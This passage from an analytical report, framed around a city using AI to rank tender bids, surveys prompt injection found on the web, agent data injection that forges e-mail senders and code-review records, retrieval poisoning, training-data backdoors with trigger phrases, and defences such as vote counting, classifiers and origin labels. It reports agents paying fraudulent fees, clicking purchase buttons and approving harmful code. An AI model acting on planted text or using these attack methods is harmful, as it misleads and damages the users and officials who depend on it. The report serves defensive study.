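Researchers had also written most of the attacks by hand or taken them from earlier work, whereas a persistent attacker would keep changing an attack until it worked. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that human attackers had nearly stopped succeeding against the newest models, but that a group of cooperating AI agents still beat every model tested, including the most resistant one in 34 of 100 scenarios.

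Most of the competition scenarios required a specific harmful action, so they don't show how often a planted sentence would change a ranking. Only the compliance-record test comes close to measuring that.

### Injections found on the open web

Tests show what an attacker could do. Searches of the web show what people have tried, but seldom whether it worked.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. They needed the sorting because most of the matching pages were articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone of voice. Other website owners wanted to add context to AI summaries,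 promote their business, or keep AI agents away. The owner of one site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a few injections that tried to steal data or delete a user's files. These were crude, and many looked like experiments. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total, so the increase could be dozens or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.

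Khodayari and colleagues searched part of the October 2025 archive and found injections in 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Site operators had written 81 per cent of these injections. Another 18 per cent were in material that others had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and only 2 per cent were in user comments and similar posts. Many of the operators were defending their content, for example by telling AI systems not to reuse personal information. The real number is probably higher, because the search relied on known English phrases and would miss injections that use unfamiliar wording or that a site shows only to AI agents.

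The injections also tend to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages and found that about two-thirds of those from a year earlier already contained an injection. An AI system that visits such a page repeatedly will therefore read the same text each time.

Few of these injections would have much effect on a current model. In the summarising test, closed commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs, while the smallest open models did so in 8 per cent of runs on plain text. A warning from the model did not guarantee safety, since in six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

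Some injections are plainly criminal. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posing as software documentation appeared high in search results. The attackers used hidden text to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and to give them ways to pay. The page showed human visitors the same payment options. In the second, attackers imitated the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site.

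Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 models. In the first test, which used no real money and set no spending limit, four models made the payment: two older Llama models from Meta, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the second, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the false site as genuine in one of the set-ups. When Zscaler included the official DeBank site in the material, no model accepted the false one. This supports the city's use of official records, because a model with a reliable reference is better able to recognise a false claim.

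Zscaler's report gives no evidence that anyone's agent paid the attackers. Their cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier frauds. Zscaler nevertheless describes its own sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, then went further and stated that the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries will count some attempts as harm.

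### Hidden prompts in academic papers

The public case most like the tender comes from academic publishing. In 2025, the press reported that researchers had hidden instructions in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the instructions asked AI reviewers for a favourable review. A researcher who submits a paper is in the same position as a bidder, and court filings and grant applications raise similar concerns.

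Kurakin and colleagues note that an AI reviewer might follow such an instruction, but they cite no paper that was accepted because of one. Such a case would be hard to prove, because a favourable review produced by hidden text looks the same as one based on the paper's merits. The hidden text is easier to find, since anyone can download a preprint and search it. Bids are usually confidential, so in the tender only the city could search them.

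## Outsiders' data mistaken for trusted data

A bid can mislead the city's AI even if it contains no command. The AI relies on facts that accompany the documents, such as who sent an e-mail or which company a register entry describes. In agent data injection, an outsider writes text that the model mistakes for trusted data of this kind. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defined the attack and tested it on commercial products.

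An agent reads two kinds of data while working, trusted and untrusted. The tool or the agent generates the trusted data, such as the sender's address that a mail service records or the name of the tool that ran. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the subject line and body of an e-mail. One e-mail therefore contains both kinds, and the model receives them in the same piece of text.

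Two formulas show how the attack differs from ordinary prompt injection. In slightly simplified notation, I is the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the text that the attacker adds to U. LLM(...) is the model's output, and ≈ means that two outputs are almost the same. An ordinary injection succeeds when

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

The attacker can write only in the untrusted data, but the model responds as if A were part of its instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

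LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The attacker has the same access as before, but the model now responds as if the tool had supplied A. The instructions don't change, so the system continues the user's task using the attacker's facts.

### A forged e-mail

Choi and colleagues illustrate the attack with an e-mail. The attacker sends it from his own address, and part of its body imitates the record of a second e-mail, with Alice's address as the sender. The mail service stores one message with the correct sender, but the model reads it as two, one of them from Alice.

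Suppose the user asks for the account number that Alice sent. The model looks for a message from Alice, finds the forged one and reports the attacker's number. *SPA* (2026) describes the same danger for payments, where an agent can follow every step of the user's plan and still send the money to an account an attacker chose.

Authenticating senders does not prevent this. Even if the mail service correctly verifies the attacker's address, the model can later misjudge where one message ends and the next begins. In the tender, a bidder could make part of an annex look like an entry from the company register, or like the start of a rival's bid with a much higher price. If the bidder instead exaggerated its turnover in its own bid, the false claim would at least appear under the bidder's name.

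An attacker can gain by forging a source because models give more weight to some sources than to others. Schuster found that every model tested preferred a claim with a named source to one without. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models accepted a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. The city wants its AI to prefer the registrar's figures to a bidder's, but a stronger preference also gives a bidder more to gain by imitating the registrar.

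### Why escaping does not protect a model

Software often passes records to a model in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks, braces and colons to show where each field begins and ends. An outsider might type these marks into a field to create a false boundary. Programmers traditionally prevent this by escaping the marks, which means adding a character that makes the receiving program treat them as ordinary text. A parser follows the rules of the format exactly, so an escaped quotation mark can't end a field.

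A language model infers structure from the text as a whole, so it may mistake a passage that resembles a record for a real one. Choi and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Forged JSON records succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases, even though the marks in them were escaped. With other marks that a parser would not accept as boundaries, including some unrelated to JSON, the success rate was between 35.8 and 43.3 per cent.

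The completeness of the forgery made more difference. Across six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.8 to 20.0 per cent for loose fields that did not form a proper record. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. When the researchers reworded forged reasoning to remove the model's usual style but keep the argument, its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

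Software can also delete the marks from outsiders' text. This reduced the attack success rate on JSON data to 3 per cent or less, but the models then answered only 68 to 72 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, down from 81 to 85 per cent. Web addresses and file paths contain many of the same marks, so deleting them damages legitimate information. A technical bid with links and part numbers could be damaged in the same way.

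### Affected products

Choi and colleagues made the attack work on several widely used agents:

| What the attacker forged | Affected products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier of a button on a web page | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | An agent summarising product reviews clicked "Buy Now" |
| The author of a comment on a software project | Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI | The agent ran a stranger's command |
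| The record of an earlier step | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent accepted harmful code without inspecting it |
| The sender of an e-mail | ChatGPT, Claude | The agent named the wrong sender |
| The author of a Slack message | Claude Code | The agent attributed the attacker's message to the channel's administrator |

The forged record of an earlier step is especially relevant to decisions. The attacker proposed a change to a program and described it in text that imitated the result of a code inspection. The agent treated the inspection as done and approved the change. A bid in the tender could likewise contain a false record of an insolvency search that found nothing, and the AI might then skip the real search.

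Many of the agents asked the user for approval before acting, but the requests gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which button. Claude Code told the user that the project's maintainer had suggested the command, because it had accepted the forged name. A procurement officer might similarly read that the register confirms a bidder's turnover, and would find the error only by opening the register herself.

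The attacker has to know the format of the data the agent receives. For some products, the researchers could find it in public code or in the agent's own output. When the developer's servers assembled the format, the researchers had to persuade the model to reveal it, which may not always work. A bidder could probably learn the format of a product he can buy more easily than that of software written for one city.

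The researchers reported the attacks to the developers before publishing. According to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), Woohyuk Choi said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack as valid, and that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". When the article appeared in July 2026, no one had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

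### Test results

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without connecting them to tools. The models answered questions about structured data, such as who wrote a comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data. On JSON data, the attack success rate ranged from 31.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On web-page data, it ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Only 45 of the 157 test cases used web-page data, and the pages were artificial.

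In one group of cases, which resembled a decision process, the models read invented records of papers submitted to a conference. The attacker controlled only a paper's title and tried to use it to change the status or average review score that the model reported.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 as an agent in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with 108 data injections and 935 ordinary injections. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases without any added defence, and in no more than 0.7 per cent with any of the defences. Data injections were much more successful:

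| Added defence | How it works | Success of data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1 per cent |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches inputs for injected commands | 50.0 per cent |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to check whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4 per cent |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the actions before reading outside data | 40.7 per cent |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7 per cent |
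| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0 per cent |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1 per cent |
| Progent | Checks actions against a policy | 22.2 per cent |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0 per cent |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 data injections, which did not contain the commands it searches for. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of them to a person, but gave the right reason only once. A reviewer who relied on the other 13 explanations would have looked for the problem in the wrong place.

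CaMeL, like the quarantined-agent design, separates reading from acting, but in both designs the model that reads the untrusted text can still extract a forged value.

These agent results come from a single model released in 2025, and newer models may read structure more reliably. The researchers also gave the attacker full knowledge of the data format, but they did not adapt their attacks to each defence.

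### Labels outside the text

In these attacks, the trusted records stayed correct. The mail service still had the right sender, and the web agent's internal map still linked each identifier to the right button. In the tender, the program that looks up the registrar's figures could therefore put them straight into the officer's comparison table. If it only adds them to the model's context, the model can mistake a forged entry in a bid for the registrar's figures.

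CaMeL's strict version provides the best evidence for keeping labels outside the text. It stopped every data injection but completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent. The normal version did worse on security, partly because a programming error dropped the labels when the reading model extracted values, so untrusted values could pass CaMeL's checks.

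Random tags interfere much less with ordinary tasks, 83.3 per cent of which were completed. The model is told to trust only fields with the right tag, which the attacker can't predict. The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example to calculate total spending. The agent included the item even though its tag was wrong. The city's AI could make the same mistake when it adds up the value of a bidder's past contracts. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses random identifiers for the elements of a page, and the button attack failed against it.

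*Caging the Agents* (2026) proposes putting the sender's details in a separate "envelope", which the model should trust over anything in the message. It cites a case in which someone changed their display name to match an agent owner's and gained full control of the agent. Anyone can choose a display name, so a verified identity in the envelope is a better basis for trust. But the model still has to recognise the real envelope and ignore an imitation in the message.

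Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that markers inside the text can't guarantee separation. They consider how accurately anyone could tell from a model's internal representation of some text whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

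error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best possible method of telling them apart is wrong 5 per cent of the time. At the level of single words, the sets must overlap, because trusted and untrusted writers use many of the same words. Deeper in the model, where representations also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt any guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. It also doesn't apply if a mechanism that outsiders can't alter enforces the separation.

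Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the model itself to accept labels supplied separately from the text. The application labels every token as coming from the operator, the model's own earlier output, the user, or an external source. The model learns what the labels mean and gives external text less influence over what it writes. Zhang and colleagues report that almost no attacks succeeded across four sets of ordinary injections, with little loss of usefulness. The defence also held against attackers who had full access to the model.

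This defence is meant to stop outsiders' text from acting as an instruction, so it leaves data injection open. An e-mail's sender field and body both come from an external source and would receive the same label. To distinguish them, the application would have to label each field separately, and the model would have to learn to treat them differently. The separation also depends on training, so it is weaker than the strict barrier that Pant and colleagues exempt from their result.

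### Instructions to trust a source

An outsider can also try to change which sources the system trusts, without altering any labels. Microsoft (2026) described companies that had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened an AI assistant with a request for a summary already filled in, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saved this instruction, the company's advantage would carry over to later conversations.

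Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different requests of this kind in web addresses that appeared in e-mail traffic. They came from 31 companies in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were available online. Microsoft counted attempts, and says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot.

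Correct origin labels would not stop this attack, because the request arrives through the user's own account. A procurement officer who clicks such a button while researching the market could leave the city's AI with a false note much like the one about a preferred supplier. Microsoft warns that the note may also lead the AI to give more weight to strangers' comments on the company's website.

Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. For a public tender, the city could keep its list of trusted sources in a file that only authorised staff can change, have an ordinary program apply it, and turn off the AI's memory.

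## False information planted in sources the system relies on

An outsider can also mislead the city's AI with an ordinary false statement. Suppose a rival publishes several web pages claiming that a bidder finished its last hospital a year late. The pages contain no instruction and don't pretend to come from anyone else. The AI finds them in a web search, correctly records where they came from, and moves the bidder down the ranking. Security researchers call this data poisoning, the planting of false or harmful material in the documents a system looks up or the data a model learns from.

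### How a planted document reaches the answer

Many AI systems draw on document collections that are too large to fit in the model's context, so a program called a retriever selects a few texts for each question. It converts the question and every text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the meanings are similar. It adds the closest matches to the context, and the model answers from them.

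*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a planted text has to meet. It has to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. These can conflict, since a text that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but wouldn't lead the model to that answer. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition.

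In their stricter test, the attacker could not see the collection or query the retriever or the model. With five planted texts per question in a collection of almost 2.7 million, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of the targeted questions. The size of the collection gave little protection because a planted text competes mainly with the few genuine texts on the same subject. Zou and colleagues also note that detectors are good at recognising injected instructions, which these texts don't need to contain.

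*PoisonedRAG* tested models that are now old, but later researchers made the attack easier to carry out. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needs only one planted text per question. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this text presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest. A model can't simply dismiss such a text, because genuine corrections look the same. Tan and colleagues also describe a "blocker" document, which makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. In the tender, an AI that can't answer whether a bidder holds a safety certificate might treat the certificate as missing.

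A bidder can predict the AI's questions if the city publishes its award criteria. If the system uses a retriever to search long bids, the bidder can write passages that closely match each criterion. Honest bidders also repeat the wording of the criteria, so the city can't treat a close match as a sign of fraud.

Test results depend on how the researchers corrupt the documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested one small model on 37 questions, using fixed rules to corrupt the passages, such as swapping one name for another. A swap can contradict the rest of the passage, which may make the change easier for the model to detect. An attacker who used a language model to write the whole passage would leave fewer contradictions.

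The city could adapt the method in *RAGStress* (2026), which tests five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on multiple-choice questions with four kinds of corruption: false facts, contradictions, mistyped numbers and irrelevant passages. The prompt doesn't mention that the passages may be wrong, so the test measures the models' default behaviour. The city could plant similar errors in a copy of its own collection, ask the system questions that city officers can already answer, and count how many of its answers change.

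### Seeding the open web

Someone who wants to influence many AI systems at once can publish false claims on the open web and wait for the systems to find them. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accused a network of websites called Pravda of doing this. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the network aims to influence chatbots instead of persuading readers directly. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, they repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time.

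Meduza's headline refers to training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrated the data chatbots retrieve. The difference affects the remedy, because an operator can immediately block a website from its search but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's account. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

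The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and for choosing obscure prompts. In their view, it had also failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic uses whatever it finds. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow prompts and 20 from the researchers' own prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers' prompts about widely debunked claims produced no answers citing Pravda sites. They argue that successful manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of prompts.

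This argument doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist who knew about data voids would try to fill them, and his articles would then appear mainly in answers to narrow questions, as they did in this test. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially. Their evidence more strongly supports the point that chatbots seldom rely on such sites when better sources are available. The difference between 33 and 5 per cent is probably largely due to how the teams chose questions and scored answers. Both teams tested the chatbots of early 2025, so neither figure shows how often current products repeat such claims.

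The reply is reassuring for most people, who rarely ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics, but the city's AI makes this kind of query whenever it looks up a bidder. A medium-sized construction company may appear on only a dozen web pages, so a rival could dominate the search results by adding a few more. Some defences have the model compare retrieved texts with its internal knowledge, but Tan and colleagues point out that this works poorly when that knowledge is limited, as it probably is for the construction company.

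A false claim can do damage even when the AI doesn't accept it. About a third of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda sites presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". If the city's AI wrote that reports conflict over whether the hospital was late, a cautious officer might mark the bidder down because of a story a rival invented. The city could use an allow-list to exclude most such pages. It could also have the AI show how many separate publishers support each claim, and tell officers to disregard claims with too few.

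### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so an outsider can try to influence a model before the city buys it. Kim and colleagues class model poisoning as an insider's attack, which they consider severe but less practical than attacks from outside. However, an outsider can publish a web page without access to the developer's systems.

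Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

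Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger phrase when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the training data.

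The models produced nonsense when the trigger phrase was present and wrote normally otherwise, so an ordinary test could easily miss the problem. They didn't learn a false fact, favour a company or carry out a harmful command. In the tender, nonsense would disrupt the ranking, but an officer would notice it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also says that attackers' main difficulty is getting their pages into the training data at all, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

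The researchers also trained models to respond to other triggers. One made a model switch from English to German, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

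Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier attack by Wan and colleagues that more closely resembles the tender. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative, and an attacker could choose a rival company's name.

A bidder could hardly use the web to poison a model for a single contract, because he would have to publish his pages before the developer collected its data, possibly years before the tender. He would have a better opportunity if the city fine-tuned its model on past bids and their scores, since every past bidder would then have written some of the training data. The city could leave bids out of the training data, or record whose bids it used so that it could retrain the model without them.

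### Separate answers and a count of votes

Systems usually put all the retrieved sources into one context, where a single false source can affect how the model uses the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead have the model answer the question from each source alone, and abstain if the source doesn't contain an answer. An ordinary program then counts the answers, so each source has at most one vote, even if it contains a hidden instruction.

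This makes it possible to calculate how much an attacker can achieve. Let k be the number of sources he can replace, and let the lead be the number of votes for the leading answer minus the number for the runner-up. By replacing a source that supported the leading answer, he can take one vote from it and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The leading answer is therefore certain to stand if

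lead > 2k

Suppose the city's AI consults ten sources on whether a bidder finished building a hospital on time. Seven say it did, two say it was late, and one doesn't mention the date, so "on time" leads by five.

| Sources replaced | Lead needed | Worst possible count | Is "on time" certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 2 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | More than 4 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | More than 6 | 4 to 5 | No |

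Replacing three sources doesn't necessarily change the answer, but the city can no longer be certain of it. The attacker gains less from replacing a source that had already said "late" or had abstained.

In practice, the city sees only the final count and doesn't know whether someone has replaced some of the sources, but the same rule applies. If the count is seven to two and at most two sources are false, restoring the original sources could reduce the lead of five by no more than four, so "on time" would still have won.

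An attacker who can only add sources has less power. If all the original sources remain, each addition gives the runner-up at most one vote, so the lead only has to exceed k. But search results usually have a fixed length, so a planted page may push a genuine one off the list. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate the lead from the genuine passages that are certain to remain.

They tested the method on 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten passages from Google Search for each. Meta's Llama 2 answered 79 per cent correctly with all the passages in one context and 78 per cent by voting among separate answers. For 69 per cent of the questions, voting guaranteed the correct answer whatever an attacker put in one planted passage. In another test, no guarantee remained when half the passages were false. Across their tests, voting took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as producing a single answer.

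### Votes on written answers

A program can easily count votes for "yes", "no" or an option on a fixed list. If the model answers in sentences, the program first has to work out which answers agree. One of Xiang and colleagues' methods counts the keywords in the separate answers, then has the model write a final answer using only the most common keywords. On questions with short written answers, this method and a related one guaranteed a correct answer in only 26 to 38 per cent of cases.

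In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that such methods lose too much information. In their design, a smaller model checks every pair of separate answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest group of sources whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of sources the search engine ranked higher. The main model reads the chosen sources together and writes the final answer.

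If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would select exactly the honest sources as long as they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues' proof for a checker that makes mistakes applies only if at most a fifth of the sources are false, the error rates are below certain limits, and there are enough sources. The checker they used scored about 91 per cent on an ordinary test and 70 per cent on a deliberately difficult one.

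Tan and colleagues' program compares the embeddings of different combinations of texts and selects a combination whose embedding is close to most of the others, so it does not need to generate a separate answer for each source. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations contain no planted texts. Ten texts form 45 pairs. If two of the texts are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are. In one test where a fifth of the retrieved texts were planted, the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time and the system answered 71 per cent of questions correctly.

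In Xiang and colleagues' tests, retrieving more passages improved the guarantees against one false passage, although the gains were smaller above ten passages. But an attacker who can publish any number of pages may supply many of the additional passages. *In RAG We Trust?* withdraws an earlier recommendation to retrieve more passages, because its experiments had always used three passages.

### When the guarantee fails

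The rule counts false sources, and one person can create several. Suppose five of the seven sources that say "on time" are news sites that reprinted the bidder's own press release. The count is still seven to two, but five of the seven answers come from the bidder. With k = 5, the lead would have to exceed ten, which is impossible with ten sources. If the city counts the reprints as one source, the result is three to two, and with a lead of one, the answer might not hold if even one source is false.

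Xiang and colleagues assume that only a few of the retrieved passages are false, because an attacker would struggle to get many pages into the top search results. That assumption is reasonable for a well-covered subject but much less so in a data void, where few genuine pages compete for those places. The owner of a large network of websites can also publish the same claim on many of them.

The city could allow one vote per publisher and have a program merge nearly identical texts. An attacker could still register websites under different names and have a language model rewrite the story for each. Honest sources can also share an error. If three newspapers independently consulted the same incorrect register entry, they would cast three wrong votes, and the program would find no copied text to merge.

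Voting doesn't help if only one source contains the answer, as with a bidder's price. The other sources would provide no answer, so the lead would be only one vote. Voting also works badly when the answer depends on facts from several sources, because no single source can answer the question. To find out whether a bidder has enough free staff to start in May, the AI might need the size of its workforce from one source and its current commitments from another. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer, and suggest splitting more complex ones into parts. The city's AI could take separate votes on the number of employees and the number already committed to other projects, and an ordinary program could then subtract the second number from the first.

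## Training models to resist injection and filtering their inputs

Voting can't protect information that appears only in the bid, such as how a company proposes to build a hospital, so the model has to read the bidder's own words. The city can choose a model trained to resist injected instructions, mark the bids as outsiders' text, or have another program screen them first. The basic versions of these methods appeared in 2023 and 2024, and developers still build on them.

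### Training a model to rank instructions

At first, developers just added a warning or a rule to the system prompt. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, a short line switched off web browsing, but attackers soon learned to switch it back on with another line.

Developers then began to train models to rank the operator's instructions above other text. A training example contains a conflict, such as operator rules that limit the model to questions about planning permission and a later message that tells it to write a poem. Developers reward the model for following the higher-ranked text and hope it will apply the same ranking to conflicts it hasn't seen.

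Early versions of this ranking were weak. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of it on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a scale where 1 is complete success for the attacker, attacks that combined several known tricks scored 0.68 on one test and 0.75 on another. The testers hadn't adapted these attacks to the ranking.

OpenAI now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find weaknesses and trains its models against what GPT-Red finds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists 99.99 per cent of attempts by a user to override higher-ranked instructions. But GPT-Red also supplies the attacks for this test, so Astra may score well partly because it has trained against the same attacker.

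### Separate slots for instructions and data

StruQ, a method from 2024, divides the model's input into a slot for the user's instruction and a slot for data. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENTSYS* that developers rewrite the training examples so that the model learns to follow instructions only from the first slot. In the tender, the officer's request would go into the first slot and the bids into the second. This separation depends on training, unlike the separation in a parameterised query.

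He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set out how such training works for an agent. The developer records what the model does when the data is clean, then adds an injection to the data and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. The training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(recorded action | context containing the injection)

where the sum runs over the steps of the task. The loss is small when the model would probably take the recorded action despite the injection, and it grows as the injection draws the model away.

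A later method, SecAlign, trains the model on two responses to each contaminated input. The model learns to prefer the response that carries out the user's task over the one that obeys the injection. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to agents.

All three methods train on injections that people wrote by hand or generated from templates. A model can learn to ignore these and still follow one that looks different.

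### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, also from 2024, requires no training. The application puts special marks around outsiders' text, or converts it into another encoding the model can read, and tells the model to treat anything in that form as data. An encoded bid no longer looks like a message from the officer. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with an input classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

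Wen and colleagues describe the technique as marking the untrusted text, while Nasr and colleagues describe it as marking the trusted text. Both versions depend on the model to notice the marks and act on them.

In a related technique, prompt sandwiching, the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The officer's request would appear both before and after the bids, so the model would be less likely to disregard it after processing several hundred pages.

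### Classifiers that screen inputs

A classifier is a separate model that reads a text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. Developers usually train a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks. If the estimate passes a threshold, the application withholds the text or refuses the request. The city could add a classifier without changing the model that ranks the bids.

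Setting the threshold to catch more attacks also makes the classifier flag more honest text. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless passages and a bid has 300 passages. If the errors are independent, an honest bid has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An officer who sees warnings on nearly every bid will soon stop reading the warnings.

Deleting the flagged text can also keep an agent from finishing its work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a test in which PromptGuard, a classifier, discarded any e-mail or document that it flagged. It blocked most of the attacks, but the agent finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks, because the discarded documents also contained information that it needed. In the tender, the city might lose a bidder's price along with the injection.

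A good score on a standard test can also be misleading. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that separated injected from clean text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69 per cent of the injections on another test. A simple attack designed to evade it succeeded every time.

Two other detectors check for injections by running a model on the text. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and if the model fails, it treats the text as an injection. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the document rather than from the user.

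### Attackers who adapt

Of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, two mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get harmful material out of the model. The other ten target prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Above 95 per cent |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95 per cent |
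| StruQ | Trains on separate slots | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on preferred responses | 96 per cent |
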